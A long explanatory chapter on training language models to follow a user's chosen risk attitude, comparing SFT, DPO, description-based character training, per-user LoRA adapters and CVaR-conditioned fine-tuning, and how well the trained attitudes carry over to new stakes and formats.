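Once a developer has chosen a risk function for a user, whether from comparisons, a questionnaire or a preset class, ordinary code can apply it to any decision that comes as a list of payoffs and odds. An agent that reads emails and compares hotels rarely gets such a list, so researchers have tried to train the model itself to follow the function. Most experiments still use lotteries, because researchers can then calculate the right answer to every question from the function.

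### Two losses and one lottery

Option A is a sure $40, and option B is a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Under CARA with α = 0.01, A has the higher utility, so the developer labels this pair "A". Suppose that before training, the model answers A with probability 0.4 and B with 0.6.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the labelled answer more probable. Its loss for this pair is

L = −log p(A),

where p(A) is the probability that the model answers A. The loss starts at 0.92 and falls to 0.22 if p(A) rises to 0.8. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over thousands of pairs.

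Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the rejected answer:

L = −log σ(η[log(p(A)/p(B)) − log(p₀(A)/p₀(B))]).

- p(A)/p(B) is the odds that the model in training picks A over B.
- p₀(A)/p₀(B) is the same odds for a frozen copy of the untrained model. Here it is 0.4/0.6, which has a logarithm of −0.41.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the curve from the logistic choice rule.
- η sets how far the model has to move away from the frozen copy before the loss levels off. A common value is 0.1.

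At the start, the two logarithms cancel and the loss is 0.69. If p(A) rises to 0.8, the difference in the brackets grows to 1.79, but with η = 0.1 the loss falls only to 0.61. The loss can still fall much further, so DPO keeps pushing the model towards A.

This matters when the labels are noisy, because in principle SFT copies the noise while DPO removes nearly all of it. Suppose the logistic rule produces the labels, and pairs like this one get the label A 80% of the time. As in behavioural cloning, the SFT loss is lowest when the model also picks A 80% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when η times the difference in the brackets equals log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With η = 0.1, a model that reached this point would pick B about once in 700,000 times, though in practice training stops much earlier. A developer who used SFT could get a similar reduction in noise by running the model at a temperature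 near zero.

### Six target functions

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on six open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They generated pairs of lotteries with average payoffs between $100 and $1,000, labelled the pairs with one of six target functions, trained each model on the labels and tested it on new pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second column gives the sure amount that is worth the same as a coin flip between $200 and $800 under each target function. A lower amount means a more cautious target.

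| Target function | Value of the flip | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, DPO | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, γ = 1 | $400 | 83.4 | 92.2 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 94.3 |
| CRRA, γ = 0.71 | $429 | 83.5 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| CRRA, γ = −5 | $713 | 92.3 | 98.3 | 94.1 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| CARA, α = 0.0004 per dollar | $482 | 73.0 | 92.1 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| CARA, α = 0.008 per dollar | $286 | 68.0 | 90.9 | 93.0 | 87.2 | 98.6 |
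| Prospect theory, reference point $500 | $430 | 85.2 | 92.6 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 94.7 |

The ceiling is the score of the target function itself. It is below 100% because the labels contain logistic noise.

DPO scored higher than SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. The four exceptions were all Qwen models with a CARA target. SFT scored higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both CARA targets, by 6.1 and 2.0 percentage points. It also scored higher on the more cautious CARA target for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by 5.8 points, and for Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.3.

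It isn't clear why DPO usually did better than SFT. According to the paper, the SFT labels included the logistic noise, while the preferred answer in DPO was always the option with the higher utility. But the noise affected only about 1.5% of labels for the more cautious CARA target, so it can't explain Llama's gap of 23 points. Both methods used the same learning rate and two passes through the data, and SFT may have needed more training. The CARA target with α = 0.0004 is nearly risk neutral, so a model that always picked the option with the higher average would match its choices whenever the averages were clearly different. Llama's score of 73% after SFT suggests that it had not learned even that rule reliably.

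*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports the opposite result. SFT led to the safe choice about 65% of the time and DPO about 46%, although the stakes were far larger than those in training. Developers should probably try both methods.

The kind of training data may matter as much as the loss. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train models on statements about enjoying or avoiding risk, but the models' choices between gambles hardly became more cautious. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train models on the gambles themselves, and those models came within ten points of the ceiling in nearly every case.

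When they put the target's choices in the prompt instead, accuracy did not improve as the number of examples rose from 0 to 40, with any model or prompting strategy they tried. This may be a limit of small models from 2024 and early 2025, since GPT-5 learned a simulated user's risk aversion fairly well from five examples in Kim and colleagues' budget task.

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model's errors lean towards more risk than the user wants or less. Two models can both score 91% when one is slightly too bold for the user and the other slightly too cautious. To tell them apart, a developer has to estimate each trained model's coefficient.

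### Matching the strength of a preference

Buchanan and Foster did estimate the coefficient. They also changed what the model learned from. The labels in the lottery experiment showed only which option was better, whereas Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B on how much better it was. The target for the gap between the model's scores for A and B came from the equation they had fitted to untrained models:

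target gap = κ[(μ_A − μ_B) − b(R_A − R_B)].

The main part of the loss is the squared difference between the actual gap and the target, averaged over the training pairs. (For errors larger than 1, the penalty grows in a straight line, which stops a few bad pairs from dominating.)

Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 12% and 20%. With κ = 1, the target gap is −5.1 if b = 0.0045 and −7.0 if b = 0.0001. B is better for any b below 0.0167, so a label that records only the better portfolio would be the same for all these values. The gap changes with b, so one exact gap is enough to calculate b if κ is known.

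Plain labels are most informative when the options are nearly tied. Buchanan and Foster show that the information in a choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. With b = 0.0045, p is about 0.6% in this example, so the choice carries roughly a fortieth of the information it would at a tie. A score gap remains informative even when the options are far from tied. Random labels also reflect the strength of preference on average, since 80% of them are A when the target probability is 80%, but many labels are needed to estimate it.

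Exact gaps are available only because the target is a formula. A real user who picks portfolio B doesn't reveal a gap of −5.1. But once the developer has fitted a function to the user's answers, they can use it to calculate gaps for as many pairs as they need for training. The model will then learn any errors in the function as precisely as the rest of it.

The method worked very well on new portfolio pairs. The estimate was 0.000087 for the target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for the target of 0.0045. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its reported figures each target is more than three standard errors from the estimate. The differences are too small to matter to an investor. Before training, Llama treated a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% as equivalent to a sure gain of 0.9%. After training towards 0.0045,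 the equivalent sure gain was 5.58%, against a target of 5.64%. After training towards 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, it was 9.92%, against a target of 9.91%.

Matching the target coefficient did not guarantee sensible choices. An earlier version of the training also hit both targets but made the model more sensitive to irrelevant options. On the paper's index of this effect, where 1 means none, Llama's score fell from 0.92 before training to 0.59 with the more cautious target and 0.36 with the nearly neutral one.

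Buchanan and Foster therefore added penalties for reacting to irrelevant options, for favouring whichever option came first and for giving answers other than A or B. The index rose to 0.80 and 0.95. The more cautious model still reacted more to irrelevant options than the untrained one did.

Raising κ from 1 to 4 for the nearly neutral target also cut the index from 0.95 to 0.50, even though κ affects only how sharply the model prefers the better option, not the risk attitude.

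This kind of training requires access to the model's raw scores and control over the loss. Developers have both with open models, but usually not with models they can fine-tune only through a company's service.

### Training from a written description

A developer can also train a model without labelling any choices. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of a risk-averse character that included the CARA formula with α = 0.01 per dollar. They chose this target for safety reasons. An AI with bad aims might accept a modest payment for cooperating with humans if it disliked gambling on a larger prize. Their training has four steps:

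1. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, gets the description in its prompt.
2. The model in training, the student, answers questions about risky decisions without seeing the description.
3. The teacher calculates how probable each word of the student's answer would be for the described character.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The experiments used 960 open-ended situations, from personal finance to charity grants, and four recent open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. The two Gemma models came close to their teachers on the main test, while the two Qwen models improved much less. In all four models, statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than rules for particular situations. Adding worked gambles to the description usually made the results worse.

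The method was less reliable at teaching the exact degree of caution. Dhoot and colleagues tested the models on gambles near the indifference point for someone with α = 0.01. The trained Gemma-4-31B answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. It had apparently learned to be risk averse but not how risk averse to be, which varies among cautious users.

### Formulas and people

The target in each of these experiments was a formula. The results show that small and medium-sized models can learn a known risk attitude, sometimes very accurately, at least on questions like those in training, but they don't show that anyone can find the right formula for a user. Suppose a user's true coefficient is 0.005 but the developer estimates 0.01. A perfectly trained model will take a sure $40 when the user would prefer a coin flip for $100, and it will still score perfectly on a test labelled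 with the developer's estimate. Wang and colleagues suggest surveying the user to find the target, but they didn't try this in their study.

The closest work with real people trains models to predict their choices. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each of whom did several of twelve tasks, some involving gambles. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another, then tested it on people who were not in the training data.

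The gains were modest. One group of tasks involved trade-offs such as risk against reward or a small payment now against a larger one later. When the model used a person's choices in one of these tasks to predict their choices in another, it gave their actual choices about 3% more probability on average than the best untrained model did. The improvement depended on reading the right person's history, so the model had learned something about individuals. This suggests that training on many people's records can teach a model to use examples in its prompt, which the models in the lottery experiment failed to do. But like a behavioural clone, the model learned people's mistakes along with their preferences.

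A developer who trains a model on a real user's choices needs to check that it has learned about that user and not about people in general. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) describes a suitable test for models that imitate survey respondents. The test randomly reassigns the predictions to other participants 10,000 times and recalculates how well they fit. If the same test is applied to risk, a model trained for Kate should predict Kate's choices better than Nate's. If it predicts both equally well, it has probably learned the average person's preferences.

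No published study seems to have trained one of the strongest 2026 models to match a chosen risk coefficient, for either a real or a simulated user. Mikaelson and colleagues measured several of these models but did not train them.

### One adapter for each user

One way to avoid keeping a separate full model for every user is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which Wang, Buchanan, Dhoot and their colleagues all used. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can represent the correction as the product of a 4,096-by-8 table and an 8-by-4,096 table, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Here 8 is the *rank* of the correction. The small tables for the whole model make up an *adapter*, and many adapters can share one copy of the original model.

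If each user has their own adapter, serving N users takes the space of one full model and N adapters, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains. In *SPRInG* (2026), a method for personalising language models, a rank-8 adapter takes up about 6.2 megabytes, so a million adapters would take about 6.2 terabytes. A million full copies of a model with eight billion parameters would take about 16,000 terabytes.

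Larger models need larger adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts the usual adapter at around 1% of the model's size and gives an example of 2-gigabyte adapters. Servers can hold thousands of adapters and process requests for different ones together, but this is harder when the adapters differ in size and popularity.

For risk preferences, training time is probably a bigger obstacle than storage. Buchanan and Foster needed 0.9 hours to train one of their models and 2.5 hours to train the other. At that rate, training adapters for a million users would take one machine between 100 and 280 years. The developer would also have to repeat the training whenever the underlying model changed, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained on.

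Sharing across users can reduce the space needed. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) calculates that for 1,024 users, a method that shares most of what it learns needs about 151 megabytes, while two methods that assemble a separate adapter for each user need 18 and 22 gigabytes.

Sharing adapters makes even more sense for risk, because a 6.2-megabyte adapter uses about three million numbers to represent an attitude that one or two numbers can describe. Everyone with the same coefficient could use the same adapter. A developer could train twenty of them, for people who value the $100 coin flip at $12, $14 and so on up to $50. Training all twenty would take one machine between 18 and 50 hours. Everyone in that range would be within $1 of the nearest adapter, which is much smaller than the error in most users' answers.

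## One model with an adjustable risk level

A developer who uses shared adapters has to train each one separately, and a user whose risk preference falls between two adapters gets the nearer one. If the model took the risk level as an input, one training run would be enough, and each user could adjust the level. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of this kind in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who trained models on statements about enjoying or avoiding risk.) Adjusting the input changes how their models behave, but it controls a different risk from the one a user takes with savings or travel plans.

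### Averaging the worst cases

The dial sets the fraction of cases that count in *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). To find the CVaR of an option at level q, take the worst fraction q of its outcomes and average them. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average, so the criterion is risk neutral. As q approaches zero, only the worst possible outcome counts. (The papers call this fraction α, the letter already in use for the CARA coefficient.)

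Suppose option A yields 8 in 90% of cases and −10 in the other 10%, while option B always yields 5. In the worst 20% of cases, A yields −10 half the time and 8 the other half, so its CVaR is −1.

| Share of cases counted | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | −10 | 5 | B |
| Worst 20% | −1 | 5 | B |
| Worst 40% | 3.5 | 5 | B |
| Worst 60% | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Worst 80% | 5.75 | 5 | A |
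| All | 6.2 | 5 | A |

A second formula gives the same numbers and is easier to use in training:

CVaR = the largest value, over all thresholds t, of t − (1/q) × E[max(t − outcome, 0)].

For A at q = 0.2, a threshold of 0 gives −5 and a threshold of 8 gives −1, the highest possible value. The best threshold is the upper edge of the worst fraction of outcomes.

### From a fixed level to a dial

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) had already applied CVaR to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, but each model had one fixed risk level, and changing it meant training again. Their method starts as ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gradually drops the best-scoring responses from each batch until the model learns only from the worst fraction. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings,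 its sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary training. The model became slightly worse at predicting normal text, and more so at stricter risk levels.

Robotics researchers had dealt with the same limitation earlier. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) describes a single navigation policy that can adapt to many measures of risk. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues let the agent set its own risk level at each step, according to how unfamiliar its surroundings were. This cut failures by a factor of up to seven, but users could not choose the risk level themselves.

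Liu and colleagues brought the adjustable level to language models. They look for the model that maximises

the average, over levels q and prompts x, of CVaR_q[score of the model's response to x at level q].

The score comes from a reward model, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw eight prompts, and for each one a level from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
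2. Generate 32 responses to each prompt at its level and score them.
3. Have a small second network predict the threshold t from the prompt and the level.
4. Value each response at t if its score is above t, and at t − (t − score)/q if it is below.
5. Move the threshold towards the point where a fraction q of the responses fall below it, and make the model more likely to give responses with high values.

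With a threshold of 8 and a risk level of 0.2, a response that scores 9 counts as 8 and one that scores 6 counts as −2, so excellent responses can't make up for bad ones. At a risk level of 0.8, the response that scores 6 counts as 5.5.

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for levels between the trained ones. The model's shortfall from the best possible CVaR is at most

ε + 2Lh,

where ε is its largest shortfall at any trained level, h is the widest gap between neighbouring trained levels, and L limits how fast CVaR can change with the level. The guarantee says almost nothing about the models they trained. By their formula, L is at least the full range of possible scores divided by the lowest level, 0.1. With gaps of 0.2, the bound on the error is at least four times the difference between the best and worst possible scores. Getting it down to a tenth of that difference would take about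 160 trained levels. The proof also takes ε as given, and the training procedure doesn't guarantee that it will be small. The case for the untrained levels therefore rests on the experiments.

### In the prompt or in the weights

The simplest way to tell the model its level is to write it at the start of the prompt, with a sentence explaining what it means. The alternative is to let the level change the weights. Liu and colleagues freeze the original weights W and train five LoRA corrections, Δ₁ to Δ₅. A small network turns the level into five mixing weights that add up to 1:

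W at level q = W + m₁(q)Δ₁ + m₂(q)Δ₂ + … + m₅(q)Δ₅.

They tried this in the attention layers, where the model relates words to one another, and in the final layer, where it scores the next token. Both versions generally did better than a model trained with the risk level in its prompt, and the attention version did slightly better than the final-layer version. It added about 1% to the size of their smallest model and 8% to the training time.

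Blending the outputs of two existing fixed-level models with neighbouring risk levels instead can produce unsafe answers far more often than balanced ones. Suppose a cautious model gives a safe answer 98% of the time, and a balanced answer and an unsafe one 1% of the time each. A bold model gives the unsafe answer 98% of the time and the other two 1% each. Averaging their token scores equally is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling. The blend therefore gives the unsafe answer 48% of the time and the balanced one, which a user in the middle presumably wants, only 5%.

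### Scores at untrained levels

Liu and colleagues tested three small models from 2023 and 2024 at risk levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, none of which they had used in training. Safe-RLHF consists of prompts that could draw harmful answers, IMDB asks for positive film reviews, and RealToxicityPrompts asks for continuations without toxic language. The researchers generated 64 responses to each prompt and averaged the scores of the worst fraction. Each table cell gives the result at 0.2 followed by the result at 0.8, and higher scores are better.

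| Benchmark and model | Level in prompt, no training | One model fixed at 0.1 | Separate model for each level | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF, Pythia-70M | 0.98, 1.63 | 8.48, 9.14 | 8.58, 9.21 | 8.54, 9.19 |
| Safe-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 1.03, 1.68 | 8.53, 9.19 | 8.57, 9.35 | 8.61, 9.38 |
| Safe-RLHF, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10, 1.76 | 8.59, 9.25 | 8.63, 9.42 | 8.68, 9.44 |
| IMDB, Pythia-70M | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.66, 0.79 | 0.68, 0.91 | 0.67, 0.90 |
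| IMDB, Pythia-2.8B | 0.59, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.91 | 0.69, 0.90 |
| Toxicity, Pythia-70M | −0.390, −0.280 | −0.105, −0.086 | −0.104, −0.079 | −0.105, −0.083 |
| Toxicity, Pythia-2.8B | −0.385, −0.275 | −0.100, −0.081 | −0.101, −0.076 | −0.102, −0.075 |

The adjustable model nearly matches a set of separately trained ones, as Liu and colleagues intended. But a single model fixed at the strictest level does too on the two benchmarks about harm. For Pythia-70M on Safe-RLHF, the fixed model was at most 0.06 points behind the adjustable one at any of the four levels, while results varied by about 0.2 between training runs. There was much reason to use a less cautious setting only on the film reviews. Liu and colleagues argue that excessive caution can make a model less helpful or less varied, but none of their benchmarks measures helpfulness, so the main benefit of a less cautious setting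 is untested.

The dial affects the model's responses. Liu and colleagues measured the worst fifth of Pythia-70M's responses on Safe-RLHF at every dial setting, and the average score fell from 8.55 at 0.16 to 6.12 at 0.46. Another of their tests, run to find out how many corrections the model needs, also shows what the dial contributes. The dial does nothing in a model with only one correction, because that correction's mixing weight is always 1. This model scored 7.6% lower on average than the one with five corrections, though it also had fewer weights to train.

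The figures for the larger models are hard to accept as independent confirmation of the Pythia-70M results. The paper gives 84 scores for Pythia-2.8B without training, with the risk level in its prompt, or after training at one fixed level. Each is higher than the matching Pythia-70M score by exactly 0.05 on Safe-RLHF, 0.01 on IMDB and 0.005 on toxicity. The fixed-level Llama models score 0.11 or 0.12 above Pythia-70M in all 20 cases. Separately trained models of such different sizes are unlikely to differ by a constant, so somebody should repeat the experiments before developers rely on the results.

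### Which risk the dial controls

CVaR is calculated over a set of possible outcomes, which in this method are the different responses that the model might generate for the same prompt. Responses vary because the model selects words partly at random. A low risk setting makes rare harmful responses rarer or milder. In one example, a user asks how to poison their boss, and Pythia-2.8B was tested at four risk levels that it had not been trained on. All four responses included a warning that the idea was illegal, but the reward model's score fell from 4.5 at risk level 0.2 to −2.3 at 0.8, where the response also suggested having a licensed professional supervise the work.

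The adjustable risk level controls how much weight the model gives to its lowest reward scores, not how much risk it accepts on a user's behalf. Suppose the prompt asks for a choice between options A and B, and the reward model scores each recommendation by its average payoff. Recommending A always scores 6.2, and recommending B always scores 5. Because neither score varies, the CVaR is 6.2 for A and 5 for B at every risk level. Recommending A therefore maximises CVaR even at the most cautious setting, although one user in ten will lose 10. Using a reward model that penalises risky advice would not help, because the penalty would be the same at every setting.

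The risk level would control the user's risk only if training scored the outcome of each recommendation. Each time the model recommended A, a simulator would draw a payoff of 8 or −10 with the right odds. At a risk level of 0.2, recommending A would be worth −1 and recommending B would be worth 5, so the model would learn to recommend B. At 0.8, it would learn to recommend A. The rest of the training loop could stay the same.

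The simulator would be the hard part. It would need realistic odds, payoffs that reflect what the user cares about, and many more draws than the present method's 32 responses per prompt, because a rare loss would usually not appear in so small a batch. If the developer knows the odds exactly, they could avoid this sampling problem by calculating each option's CVaR and using it as the score.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) illustrates another difficulty, which arises in tasks with several steps. An agent judges plans by their average outcome in the worst 10% of cases, which is their CVaR at level 0.1. It has a 90% chance of earning 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a second choice, between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. Before it starts, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and the plan to take the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0, so it plans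 to gamble. If it reaches the second choice, the worst 10% of the gamble is −2, so it takes the sure 0 instead. An agent with its risk level fixed at 0.1 would therefore abandon its own plan. Raising the level to 1 at the second choice would prevent this, because the original plan's worst 10% of cases are all the cases in which the agent reaches that choice. The user's setting would then apply to the task as a whole, and the agent would have to work out the level for each step.

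### Turning a user's answers into a setting

If a dial did control the user's risk, the developer would still have to choose its position. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent could show the user a price list during a calibration phase, with choices from the agent's own area of work. The Holt and Laury list converts easily. In a row where the chance of the higher payoff is p, the CVaR of the safer option A is 2.00 − 0.40(1 − p)/q and that of option B is 3.85 − 3.75(1 − p)/q, provided that q is larger than 1 − p. The two are equal when q is about 1.81(1 − p), which gives these settings:

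| Safe choices out of ten | Dial setting |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.91 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.18 to 0.36 |
| 9 | Below 0.18 |

One mistaken choice in the task would change the risk level by about 0.18. People who make fewer than four safe choices are risk-seeking, and no available level matches them because the range stops at risk neutrality. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, they made up 6% to 15% of Holt and Laury's subjects, depending on the version of the task.

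One setting would also fit many users badly. Multiplying every payoff by 90 multiplies every CVaR by 90, so a given setting implies the same choices whatever the stakes. Holt and Laury's subjects, who grew more cautious as the cash stakes rose, would need a setting near 0.8 for small sums and below 0.55 for large ones. CVaR also ignores the best outcomes. Kate, who values the $100 coin flip at $38, would get a setting of 0.81, and an agent with that setting would value a 10% chance of $100 at $0. Under the CARA curve that fits her answer about the flip, this chance is worth $6.50.

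Combining several CVaR levels is more flexible, and two teams have studied how to infer such combinations. In *Randomization of Spectral Risk Measure and Distributional Robustness* (2022), a simulated person with a weighted mix of three levels chooses between pairs of lotteries, and each choice narrows down the possible weights. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) prove that enough random questions will identify a person's risk attitude if it is on a list of candidates. In their simulations, well-designed questions identified it much faster. They had automated investment advisers in mind but did not test the method on real clients.

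Gagne and Dayan fitted CVaR levels to the choices of 792 people in a 200-round game, where participants had to learn a drifting chance of winning from experience. Many appeared strongly averse to risk, with levels below 0.2. But allowing for risk aversion improved the fit for only 40% of participants, after a correction for the model's extra parameters. Gagne and Dayan also simulated players with known levels and estimated those levels from the players' choices. The rank correlation between the true and estimated levels was 0.71, so even players who follow the theory perfectly would often get the wrong setting. As in the driving-simulator study, the fitted level also mixes dislike of risk with dislike of unknown odds.

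Liu and colleagues mention this kind of fitting as a possible way to choose the risk level for a language model, but leave the problem open. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend restricting users to a range that the developer has tested. No published study seems to have set a language model's risk level from a real user's answers. Doing this with current models would achieve little, because setting the level to Kate's 0.81 would change how the model handles harmful requests, not which restaurant it books.

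## Whether a trained risk attitude carries over to new situations

The lottery experiments trained and tested models on the same kind of question. An agent trained on choices between small sums of money will soon face other kinds of decisions, and its training may not affect how it makes them. Five changes in the situation matter most for an agent that acts for a user.

| What changes | Example, for a model trained on small money gambles |
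|---|---|
| The stakes | Moving a pension instead of betting $100 |
| The good | Risking a long delay or an injury instead of dollars |
| The form of the question | Dividing a budget instead of picking A or B |
| The way of acting | Placing an order through a trading tool instead of answering in text |
| The person affected | Risking the user's savings instead of money described as the model's own |

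An agent's risk attitude should stay the same when only the format or tool changes, because the user still wants the same things. It may need to change when the decision concerns a different good, since many people in the German survey were bolder in one part of life than in another. If someone is bold about travel but cautious about health, an agent that applied their attitude to travel when choosing their medical treatment would take risks they would refuse.

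A risk attitude that suits small stakes can also be wrong for larger ones. For example, a CARA coefficient that fits a user's small bets can make an agent far too cautious with the user's savings.

A risk attitude that doesn't carry over to new situations is also unsafe. If training on travel choices doesn't affect medical choices, the agent makes medical choices with the model's default attitude, which matches the user's only by chance. A developer therefore has to compare the agent with the user separately in each area.

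### Four lotteries and five areas of life

Wang and colleagues tested their DPO-trained models on choices between four lotteries instead of two. Averaged over the six models and six target functions, accuracy fell from 91% to 80% (guessing among four would score 25%). The labels were noisier in the new test, and the target functions' own average score fell from 97% to 92%, which could explain nearly half of the drop. Noise can't explain why the models trained on the most risk-seeking target (CRRA with γ = −5) lost between 9 and 16 points, because that target itself scored almost 100% on both tests.

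Even with that loss, the risk attitude may have carried over. The models may have done worse only because four options gave them more chances to make the errors they already made with two. To pick the best of four options, a model has to rank it above three others. If it gets each comparison right 91% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pick the best option about 75% of the time.

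Wang and colleagues also gave the models trained on CRRA targets the DOSPERT questionnaire, which asks how likely someone is to take various risks, and how risky each one seems, in five areas: finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Training on money lotteries changed the answers about financial risk-taking much more than those about the other four areas. This would suit a user who is bold only with money. To match a user's attitude to risk in the other areas, the developer would need examples from them.

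The model trained on the boldest target also gave the lowest risk ratings. Wang and colleagues interpret this as greater tolerance of risk, but it could be a harmful side effect. A bold user wants an agent that accepts danger without underestimating it, particularly if the user relies on the agent to assess how dangerous something is.

### From $100 to astronomical sums

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of stakes. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, using CARA with α = 0.01 per dollar as the target, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. At those stakes, the safe option offered a higher chance of a smaller prize, and the risky option offered a lower chance of an enormous one.

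| Method | Safe choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| SFT on worked answers | about 70% |
| SFT with some exactly tied options ("tie training") | about 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

(The slightly lower figures for SFT and DPO given earlier come from the abstract on the conference website.)

Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the model's weights. According to the conference abstract, steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma models and better on Llama. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more reliable results with vectors found by matching a model's behaviour to its internal activity. How well steering works may therefore depend on the model and on the method used to find the vector.

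Caution clearly carried over to much larger stakes, though even the best models took the risky option about three times in ten. It is less clear that the models kept the right degree of caution. In one medium-stakes question from the benchmark, an agent with $70,000 chooses between two options:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000

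The target utility function ranks the first option higher because it carries a smaller chance of losing everything. But every CARA utility function with a coefficient above about 0.000024 gives the same ranking, and that coefficient is 400 times less cautious than the target of 0.01. A model could therefore answer many such questions correctly without having learned a coefficient close to the target.

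This study and the one by Dhoot and colleagues both aim to make AI agents cautious for safety reasons, so they are only indirectly relevant to users' attitudes. Not many people would want the risk attitude that both studies use as a target. In another benchmark question, an agent with that attitude would choose an 82% chance of $749 over an option with an 80% chance of paying at least $1,810. The second option has a 6% chance of paying only $10.50, and the CARA curve is so flat above a few hundred dollars that the larger prizes add very little utility.

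Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, argue for this kind of target but admit that it can look silly, because an AI with these preferences would take a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe. They reply that an AI's attitude to risk doesn't have to seem sensible to humans. That reply doesn't apply to an agent acting on a user's behalf, because the user has to find the agent's attitude to risk sensible.

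### Worked answers against a written description

A model that learns from worked gambles may learn their format along with the risk attitude. Dhoot and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on a written description of a cautious character and on situations that contained no menus of gambles. For comparison, they trained the same four models on the benchmark's menus with SFT, tie training and DPO.

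They then changed the format in four ways: placing the decision inside a larger task, having the model act through a tool, replacing the numerical odds with words such as "likely", and asking what share of a budget to put into a gamble. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the target function. The description column gives each model's result with the best of twelve versions of the description.

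| Model | Original menu: untrained | Original menu: description | Changed formats: untrained | Changed formats: description | Changed formats: SFT | Changed formats: tie training | Changed formats: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 | 54 | 55 | 90 | 55 | 57 | 52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 39 | 28 | 95 | 46 | 50 | 49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 86 | 47 | 77 | 85 | 83 | 46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 | 91 | 53 | 75 | 63 | 83 | 51 |

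On the two Qwen models, the description did far better in the changed formats than any method that used the benchmark's menus. Tie training beat the description on both Gemma models, and SFT beat it on the smaller one, while DPO hardly changed either model. The comparison somewhat favours the description, because Dhoot and colleagues chose the best of twelve versions of it but ran each of the other methods once. This advantage is limited because they chose the version using the original menu, before testing the changed formats.

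The Qwen models trained on the description did much better in the unfamiliar formats than on the original menu, probably because of the instructions. In the menu test, models had to think briefly and return only the label of their choice, whereas the description requires them to write out an expected-utility calculation before choosing. The changed formats had no such limit, and when dividing a budget, the two Qwen models typically wrote about 3,900 and 2,500 tokens. They seem to have learned to be cautious when they calculate, but not when they answer quickly. A developer who shortened such an agent's reasoning to save money could therefore lose much of the trained risk attitude.

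The amount of training also mattered. The full runs used between 24 and 31 million tokens. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens of their own answers and then improved sharply, so a developer who stopped a run early would have concluded that the method didn't work. The Qwen models improved early and then levelled off.

### When the menu disappears

Of the changed formats, dividing a budget is closest to an investment agent's job, and it produced the worst failures. Under the target function, the right share to put into the gamble ranged from 8% to 69%, with a median of 13%. After SFT, both Qwen models typically put in the whole budget, in answers about nine tokens long. Although Qwen3.5-9B had been trained on cautious choices from a menu, it became bolder on this task, with 98% of its answers closest to what a risk-neutral agent would do, compared with 86% before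 training.

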